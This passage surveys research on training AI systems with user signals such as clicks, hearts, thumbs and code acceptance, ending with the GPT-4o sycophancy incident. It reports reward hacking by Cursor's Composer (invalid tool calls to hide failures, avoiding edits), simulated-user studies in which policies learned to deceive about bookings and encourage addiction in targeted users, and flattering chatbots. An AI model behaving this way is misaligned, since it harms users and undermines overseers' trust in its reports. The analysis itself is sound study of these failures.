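A review's text contains far more information than its star rating. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon, built preference pairs from such text in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*. A language model reads a person's text, such as a cook's argument for searing steak in a cast-iron pan, and writes a question that the text answers. The policy then writes several answers to that question. A judge model scores them using the cook's text as a reference, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair.

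The team applied this to 60,000 texts, including web pages and Stack Exchange posts. On Alpaca Eval, adjusted for length, the trained policy won 35.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. The same training method won 26.6% when it used a standard set of questions and no reference texts. That comparison changes the questions and the references together, but two others isolate the references:

- The judge model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's preferences 66% of the time when it could read the person's text, and 55% when it could not.
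- A policy trained on Goodreads book reviews won 27% of comparisons and lost 17% against one trained on the same reviews without references. The rest were ties.

GPT-4 Turbo judged all of these tests, so they don't show what readers would prefer.

When a developer uses a cook's writing as preference data, the cook's opinion decides which answer wins, even though the cook never judged a chatbot's answer. If the cook dislikes grilling, an answer that recommends the grill loses, even if many people enjoy grilled steak. This matters little when a question has a correct answer, but on questions of taste the reward depends on whose text the developer happened to collect.

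*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on likes, shares, dislikes and comments from a Chinese short-video platform. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, which runs such platforms. The simulator predicted how many stars people would give to products on Amazon and businesses in New York, and the researchers used these predictions, rather than customers' actual ratings, as the reward for a small recommender. The recommender matched or beat much larger models at picking a person's preferred item from a list. The lists came from old reviews, so the result is weak evidence of how customers would react to its recommendations.

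### Contest votes as a measure of beauty

Developers of image generators have widely used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that rates pictures from 1 to 10. LAION, the nonprofit behind it, used its scores to select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the predictor's training data. About 60% of the images were entries in DPChallenge, an online photography contest, with around 200 votes each. Another 34% were AI-generated images that 294 enthusiasts had rated, usually one person per image. Eighteen volunteers had rated the remaining 6%.

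Contest voters judged each photograph against others on the same theme, such as skyscapes, so a score of 6 in one contest doesn't mean the same as a 6 in another. Photographs on grim themes such as fear received lower scores. LAION pooled all the scores as if they were on one scale. A predictor trained on them could learn to give frightening pictures low scores even when they are good.

Taylor and colleagues then scored large collections of art. The predictor gave scores of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, but to only 1 of 762 works by Pablo Picasso. Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art reached 6.5, and none of them came from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. The medium explains part of this, since the predictor also gave low scores to European sculpture and furniture.

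In LAION's own data, a disproportionate share of high-scoring images had captions that mention women. However, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) argues that earlier audits of such scores did not separate a person's demographic traits from the picture's composition. Counting captions can't show whether the predictor gives higher scores to women or to the kind of photograph in which they often appear.

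The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a rival scorer, describes a different bias. It found that the LAION score rated anime and casual snapshots too highly and had a correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings in the developers' own benchmark. The report attributes the bias to training images from AI-art communities, while Taylor and colleagues suggest that the contest photographs explain the preference for realism. Retraining the predictor with each source removed in turn would test both explanations.

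Researchers have also used the score directly as a reward. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each step as a decision, and used it to reward the finished image with its aesthetic score. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared DDPO with other methods, including its own. The last column below is the score from ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences.

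| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT, another earlier method | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Lee and colleagues' method with a drift penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

Both earlier methods raised the images' aesthetic scores but made the images more alike and lowered their ImageReward scores. Lee and colleagues stopped these runs before the damage became severe, so longer training would probably give worse results. The ImageReward scores for the earlier methods varied widely between runs, though, and the last row shows that the aesthetic score can rise without lowering ImageReward.

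The aesthetic predictor's only input is the image, so it can't give a beautiful mountain lake a lower score when the user asked for a crumpled bus ticket. Contest votes may be a reasonable guide to which of two suitable pictures looks better, but they contain no information about whether a picture fits the prompt.

### Ad clicks on Facebook

The largest live trial took place at Meta, whose Text Generation tool suggests other versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad at once. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), all current or former Meta employees, trained the model behind this tool on past clicks.

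An ad's click rate also depends on its picture and audience, so comparing two unrelated ads wouldn't isolate the effect of the text. Meta already had a feature that let advertisers test several human-written texts with the same image, title and targeting. The team took English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times each. It paired versions that differed only in body text and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. This produced about 7 million preference pairs.

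The comparison still isn't perfectly fair. Meta's system looks for the most engaging version while the ad is running, so the two texts may have reached different mixes of people.

The reward model predicted the winner of new pairs only about 57% of the time, probably in part because the labels are noisy. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times. The better text will get more clicks less than two thirds of the time, so even a reward model that always picked the text with the higher true rate would look inaccurate on such pairs.

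Optimisation can also amplify a slight advantage, as it did with the narrow preference for jokes in the earlier example. If texts that open with a discount win 57% of comparisons, optimisation at β = 10 would raise their share of the policy's output from 50% to 94%. This can be useful in an ad tool if the reward model has found something that really attracts clicks. The 57% win rate alone isn't enough evidence of that, because a reward model can reach it by favouring a superficial trait.

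Length was one such risk. During training, the policy tended to write longer and longer ads, so the team subtracted a penalty for every token:

training objective = reward − β × drift from the starting model − α × length

This β has a different role from the one above. A larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether longer ads had really earned more clicks or whether the reward model exaggerated a small difference, as Singhal and colleagues' reward models did.

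The length penalty did not prevent all reward hacking. After enough training, the reward kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The team chose an earlier version of the policy using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments, so the final product depended on some labels made for the purpose.

The A/B test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers. Meta randomly gave about half of them the new model, AdLlama, and the others a model trained only to imitate selected ads. Meta measured the click rate across all the ads each advertiser created to prompt an action such as a purchase, including ads written without the model's suggestions.

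| Analysis | Imitation model | AdLlama | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for advertisers' characteristics | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | 6.7% (p = 0.03) |
| Total clicks divided by total views | 3.04% | 3.44% | 13% (p = 0.005) |

The standard error of the adjusted estimate implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The trial is good evidence that AdLlama increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

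The result also doesn't show that each AdLlama text was better. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 versions of their ads, compared with 16.8 in the other group, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Meta's system favours versions that attract clicks, so having more versions to choose from may explain part of the gain.

A click is close to what an advertiser wants, though most would prefer a sale. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. A click is a weaker sign of benefit to the reader, because it may lead to a useful product or a disappointing page. The trial did not measure whether people were glad they had clicked.

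### Headlines and clickbait

News publishers have optimised for clicks for much longer than AI developers have. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy tested several headlines for each article on randomly chosen readers. As *LOLA* (2024) explains, these readers saw the headline and sometimes a picture, but not the article, so their clicks couldn't reflect whether it was worth reading. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) credits Upworthy with creating much of the style now known as clickbait, including two-sentence headlines, lists and overly emotional language. Human editors wrote those headlines, so optimising for clicks can encourage clickbait without AI.

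Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of Upworthy's headline tests. It picked the more-clicked headline 86.5% of the time. When they asked the same model which headline it would click, it was right 53.7% of the time, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.1%.

Jung and An took only the most clearly separated pair from each test and skipped tests without a statistically significant difference. Meta's team describes no such filter, so these results don't mean that headlines are far more predictable than ads.

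Before training on clicks, the model favoured headlines with question marks, although these lost more often than their rivals. Training corrected this, so rewarding clicks would discourage at least one style that people associate with clickbait. Other clickbait techniques may still be rewarded. In one pair, readers had to click to find out which superhero was meant in "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree", which had a click rate of 1.20%. The other headline named Batman and ended in a question, and its click rate was 0.27%.

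A model that predicts clicks could serve as a reward model for writing headlines, but Jung and An did not test this. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) comes closer to the writing task, but its training data consists of clickbait that GPT-4o-mini wrote on request, not headlines that readers had clicked. Neither experiment shows whether a policy rewarded for real clicks would write more clickbait. A useful test would also include asking readers, after they finish the article, whether the headline had misled them.

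Clicks are also unusually easy to predict from a headline, because the headline is nearly all that readers see before deciding whether to click. Jung and An's method worked much less well for watch time on short videos. Given only the captions of two videos, a model trained on watch data correctly identified the one a user had watched longer in 56% of pairs, so a reward model for captions trained on watch time would learn mostly from noise.

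### Code that programmers accept

Cursor sells a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company used these responses directly as rewards, without training a reward model to predict them. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then

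expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A reward for acceptances with no penalty for rejections would encourage it to interrupt constantly.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted ones. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, for example, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

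Acceptance is close to Cursor's goal of showing suggestions that programmers want, but programmers accept code before it has run. They may accept a suggestion because it is nearly right and quick to fix, or accept a bug without noticing. Rejections can be just as ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of the method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who takes longer than that to read a long suggestion would therefore produce a negative label.

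Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company could release a new version every five hours, each trained on users' responses to the previous one. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. These measures may also overlap with the reward, which is partly based on the model's edits, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

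Cursor also disclosed two cases of reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls, which must be in the correct format. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

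Moderation records also have selection bias, because they omit abuse that nobody reports. The bias here is unusual because the policy could remove its own failures from the data, and training rewarded it for doing so. Any rule for discarding examples could create the same incentive if the policy's behaviour affects which examples the developer discards.

In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, and under the simplified Tab reward, doing nothing is right when success is unlikely. But Cursor says a quirk in Composer's reward meant the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. This would happen if the reward punished bad edits but didn't reward good ones enough. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

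Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in a live product, because real users notice when the model fails to help, and each attempt serves as a bug report. They add that the reward must capture what users want, which was in doubt in both cases. Cursor caught the second through its own monitoring, not through a fall in the reward. A fault that users don't notice, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works, could remain in the codebase and count as a success.

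Reward hacking can also occur when automatic tests replace user responses. Cursor trained a later model partly on artificial programming tasks with tests as the reward, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports unexpected reward hacking on those tasks. Longer tasks may provide better labels, because the user judges a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. But they also provide fewer labels, and Jackson and colleagues say that even the current signal is noisy enough to need large batches of data.

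## Chat assistants trained on users' reactions: simulations, live trials and an incident

Developers of chat assistants train on user signals, meaning things people do while using a product, such as giving a thumbs-up or a heart, or sending another message. Users give these signals for free, and they have their own purposes for using the assistant, which an annotator can only guess at. But someone who accepts bad advice from a chatbot may not find out for months, and may never connect the result with the conversation, whereas a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion often finds out when the code fails.

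### Picking the reply that gets a reaction

An early comparison of such signals used BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, took 3.1 million of its replies and labelled each one by what the person did next. One rule counted a reply as good if the person answered at all, another if the answer had at least 20 words, and a third if the answer had at least five words and a separate program classified it as joyful. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it for best-of-N sampling with 20 candidates.

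Crowd-workers then compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Label used to select replies | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% | 11.5% |
| Person answered | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16% |
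| Answer of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Joyful answer | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 12% |

Selecting for messages likely to get any answer at all did not improve the bot's replies and made more of them controversial. Pang and colleagues suspect that this is because people answer remarks that annoy them, sometimes at length. Crowd-workers preferred the 20-word rule by the largest margin, even though it selected more unfriendly replies than BlenderBot normally gave. A developer who looked only at overall preference would have missed the increase in unfriendly replies.

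These percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per version. If so, the drop in controversial replies under the joy rule is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise under the "person answered" rule could just about be explained by it. Pang and colleagues also point out a drawback of the joy rule that the table doesn't show: a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's terrible day.

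The team also tried to predict how much the person would write in the rest of the conversation and how many more messages they would send, but could not train an effective reward model on either. A single reply probably has little influence on what someone types ten messages later. Immediate reactions are easier to predict, so developers have a practical reason to reward them even when they care about longer-term effects.

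### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

BlenderBot's policy was unchanged, so the reward models could only choose among replies it already tended to write. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead trained a policy repeatedly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down it received. A language model simulated each user, and the researchers designed the situations so that harmful replies could win approval. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy discovers and exploits users who approve of harmful replies, but does not estimate how common such users are.

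The starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training.

| Situation | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs again | Encourage it |
| A booking fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
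| A political question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. The starting policy had rarely shown it, except in some of the advice about risky choices and on the political questions, where it already tended to agree. The behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most real people would presumably object to a chatbot that encouraged an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first situation with a mixed population in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The policy learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged their addiction, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

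A hypothetical example shows why so few users are enough to change what a policy learns. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 20% of the time, and the other 2% do the reverse. A policy gets approval 78.8% of the time if it is honest with everyone, 21.2% if it encourages everyone, and 80%, the highest rate available, if it encourages only the 2% and is honest with the rest. Training that maximises average approval favours this last policy, and a live trial that measured approval would record a small improvement over honesty with everyone.

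Purpose-made labels offer some protection here. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only exploit weaknesses that annotators share. When the user rates the reply instead, the policy can use what the user's messages reveal to exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores often stayed close to the original model's even when every simulated user rewarded harm, and there was no difference when only 2% did. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, benchmark scores improved but harmful advice decreased only a little.

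They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The policy stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter removed lies more reliably than discouragement, so training continued to reward discouragement.

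Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated reactions are unrealistic, especially in conversations with undecided users. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but the simulated minority, 2% of users, behaved consistently and had recognisable backgrounds. Real users may be less predictable and therefore harder to target.

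### Longer chats and returning users

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes trials that openly aimed to keep these users engaged. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels. It produced four replies to each message, and a small reward model chose the one to show.

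The company compared reward models trained on different labels. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, and another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button to regenerate it. Over thirty days, the company randomly assigned new users to a chatbot with one of these reward models or to a chatbot with none. The table shows changes relative to the group whose chatbot had no reward model.

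| Reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. The reported margins in the last column are about ±4.5 percentage points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. This result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' warning that a longer session may or may not be a better one. Users may have continued some conversations because the character kept raising questions, and may have regenerated replies when the story went wrong.

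A return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session, but only if people can tell in advance whether a visit will be good for them. Chai did not ask users whether they were glad they had come back. Irvine and colleagues don't report whether the selected replies were more provocative, as BlenderBot's were under a similar label.

The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars barely changed conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points), while one that predicted whether it would get at least three raised it by 9.8%. When most ratings are the maximum, a low rating carries more information than a high one.

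Engagement also depended on things other than what the reply said. When the company deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. A reward model trained on data from a period when replies were slow could therefore learn to score those replies too low.

### One heart in a thousand replies

Meta tried a rarer and apparently clearer signal in its Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a love reaction in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. About 0.1% of replies receive one.

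The team chose hearts partly because they predicted retention, which it defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day. When the share of first-day replies that a user gave a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations control for a few other differences between users, but people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

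The researchers built the reward model from a million replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Loved replies made up 10% of the data, a hundred times their natural share, because a classifier learns little from a very rare label. Every other reply counted as a negative, although many users must have liked a reply without sending a heart. Methods that model who reacts, covered in the next section, try to separate those replies from ones users didn't like.

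The reward model scored 0.85 at distinguishing loved replies from others, where 0.5 is guessing. But the replies in that test came from different conversations. If people send more hearts in companionship chats than in homework chats, a model can score well by recognising the kind of chat, even if it can't identify the better of two replies to the same person.

Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on such unpaired labels can learn to compare replies. They took preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, randomly discarded one reply from each and labelled the other "accepted" or "rejected". A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at comparisons than one trained on full pairs. This is encouraging, but the random choice gave every kind of prompt the same chance of a positive label. With real hearts that chance varies, and the experiment did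 not test whether a model can still learn to compare replies when it does.

Better evidence comes from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts. The researchers had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for its answers. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions Meta had measured in user tests. A developer could therefore use the score to predict how many hearts a new version will attract. Ten versions is a small sample, though, and a policy trained to raise the score may do so in ways that earlier versions did not.

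### The three-arm trial

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Training for all three used two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on annotators' comparisons. The versions differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

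| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version clearly earned more hearts. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats a million prompts as independent, but one enthusiastic user may send many of the hearts.

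Han and colleagues report a helpfulness loss of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores have meaning. Adding ten to every score would turn the 16% loss into about 2%. Taken at face value, the aggressive version's difference of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, and the moderate version's difference of 0.07 means about 52%. The aggressive version's loss is therefore noticeable but not disastrous, and the moderate version's is small.

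The changes were mostly in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the low scores for refusals.

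The trial shows that Meta can get users to send more hearts, but not that those users were better off or more likely to stay. Even if hearts caused retention at the rate the earlier correlation suggests, the aggressive version's 28% increase in hearts would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, because hearts are very rare. The researchers may have made the chatbot more pleasant in ways that hearts barely reflect, but the heart count alone can't establish that.

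### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The rise in "bye" is unusually easy to trace to the training labels. Users often send a heart to end a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to receive a heart. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, and the policy learned to produce them.

Some of these farewells made no sense. When one user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, a high-scoring reply was to say it had been nice chatting and wish them a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and said it again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, since users tend to give hearts when a conversation is ending and a question keeps it going.

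Optimisation thus turned a doubled chance of a heart, a modest difference in the labels, into nearly four times as many farewells. But the farewells explain little of the 28% gain. If replies with "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total number of hearts by about 2%. The rest must come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. Removing the farewells, the hack that a reader could spot, would therefore leave most of the policy's new behaviour in place.

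Before training the policy, Meta checked that the reward model did not take the shortcut of favouring long replies, and the length of the policy's replies changed by no more than 2%. When the researchers read loved replies, they also saw that many ended a conversation, and the reward model's highest-scoring replies were often farewells. An audit like Movva and colleagues' could measure such a pattern before a developer trains a policy.

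Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the moderate weight, and they suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Under that rule, a goodbye could still earn a reward when the user is leaving, but not when the user has just said hello.

### Four biases in Meta's user signals

Another Meta team, which was building models for the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, had more trouble with user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions made between early 2024 and spring 2025. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. It found four biases that made these models unsuitable as direct rewards.

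Feedback often arrives late. A user who asks for a holiday plan may leave the assistant's question about the budget unrated, then give a thumbs-up to the finished plan two messages later. A model trained on those ratings learns to favor long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer good. Cursor's coding agent had the opposite incentive, because it could put off the risk of a bad edit by asking a question. Whether a policy asks too many or too few questions depends on which message in the exchange gets the label.

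Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments. Nie and colleagues found that this made their models favour flattery, which matches the farewells in the love-reaction trial.

The share of positive reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose users give hearts to 3 in 1,000 romantic role-play replies and 1 in 1,000 answers about tax. A reward model can predict hearts fairly well by detecting romance, without judging quality. This does no harm when the model compares two equally dry answers about tax. But if one of them is flirtatious, the model may score it higher because it resembles conversations that get hearts.

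Satisfaction also carries over from earlier turns. Someone delighted by a joke may send a heart after the next reply, even if that reply is ordinary. The reward model then bases its score more on the user's earlier mood than on the reply. That mood is the same for all replies to a given message, so it cancels out when a developer compares them, but the model has still learned less about the replies themselves.

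### The version that failed

The twelfth version, V12, came out in November 2024. Meta compared it with its predecessor using two reward models. The one for users' conversations scored V12's replies higher 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version. With the one for conversations with internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, the share of people using the characters hardly changed, and activity per active user fell by 2.9%, with a margin of 2.7 points. The previous version had raised that activity by 18.2%.

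Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed V12 into a region where the reward model was unreliable, and they now aim to keep win rates from that model below 65%. Their own results give that limit mixed support, since V11 and V14 had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1% on users' conversations and both greatly increased engagement. Disagreement between the two reward models set V12 apart and is probably the better warning sign, although the evidence for it is a single failure.

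Nie and colleagues cite V12 and the four biases as reasons not to use user signals in direct reinforcement learning. But both win rates came from models of annotators' preferences, and they don't show how much the user signals contributed to V12's failure. The failure is good evidence that overoptimising a reward model can backfire on real users, but much weaker evidence that user signals are worse than purpose-made labels.

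Meta kept two of the signals, continued conversation and thumbs-up, to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling. This is a more limited use than reinforcement learning because each round can only choose among replies that existing models already write, while a policy trained with reinforcement learning can keep moving towards whatever scores highest.

Such habits can also come from sources other than the labels. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly earn a reward. The policy's emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the earlier conversation, whose style the policy imitates and can exaggerate. Similar imitation may have contributed to the repeated goodbyes, since a chatbot that has just said "bye" can copy its own message.

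Meta did not reward reactions directly, but engagement was still the goal, and the company judged each version by an A/B test. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased engagement over the one before. Choosing releases this way is a slow form of best-of-N sampling, with whole models as the candidates and users' behaviour as the score. A change in tone that makes people use a character more can therefore stay in the model even if no reward model rewarded it.

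### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company responded on Sunday the 27th by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

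In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but believes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

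The thumbs reward was one of several changes in the update. Others included more recent training data and a change in how the model used memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

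A release can fail even though each of its changes passed testing separately. In an invented example, suppose the old rewards scored a flattering reply 0.5 below an honest one, and three changes each raise the flattering reply's score by 0.2. The flattering reply still scores 0.3 lower with any one change and 0.1 lower with any two, so testing each change separately doesn't reveal a problem. With all three, it scores 0.1 higher, and optimisation then pushes the policy towards flattery.

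### Why the A/B tests did not stop it

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how they used the product. The results were positive, as one would expect if training had taught the model to please users, because the test measured success by the same kind of reaction used in training. This resembles checking a reward model trained on forum votes against more votes from the same forum.

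Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The company gave more weight to favourable numbers from many people than to a vague worry from a few, and later called this the wrong decision.

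Later reporting complicates the company's first explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that a version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because people came back to it more often. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become key measures of success. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly warned that HH was too sycophantic.

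If that is right, the problem went beyond short-term feedback. Return visits take longer to observe than a thumbs-up, and at Chai they seemed a better guide than conversation length, but they also favoured the sycophantic version. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help only if the company measures satisfaction by something other than whether people return. Flattery may keep people coming back for weeks before it harms them, and some may never notice the harm.

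OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Such a rule would have applied in April, when testers had doubts but the metrics looked good. OpenAI did not commit in either of its accounts to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

### Why the case cannot isolate one cause

Thumbs data probably contributed to the update's sycophancy. People often cite the update as proof that training on thumbs makes a chatbot sycophantic, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reports no versions trained with one change left out at a time. In the invented example above, removing any one of the three changes would have prevented the failure, so no single change can be called the real cause.

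Memory could plausibly have made the chatbot more agreeable even if OpenAI had never trained it on thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI says that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a short profile of the user was enough to make existing models agree inappropriately more often.

The two accounts also leave the role of thumbs data unclear. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down as signals that OpenAI routinely uses to teach its models, while the later one calls the thumbs reward an addition. The company may have given the data less weight before, or used it in a milder way, such as to choose examples for the model to imitate. If so, how and how heavily OpenAI used thumbs data mattered more than whether it used the data at all, which would fit Meta's experience with different weights on hearts.

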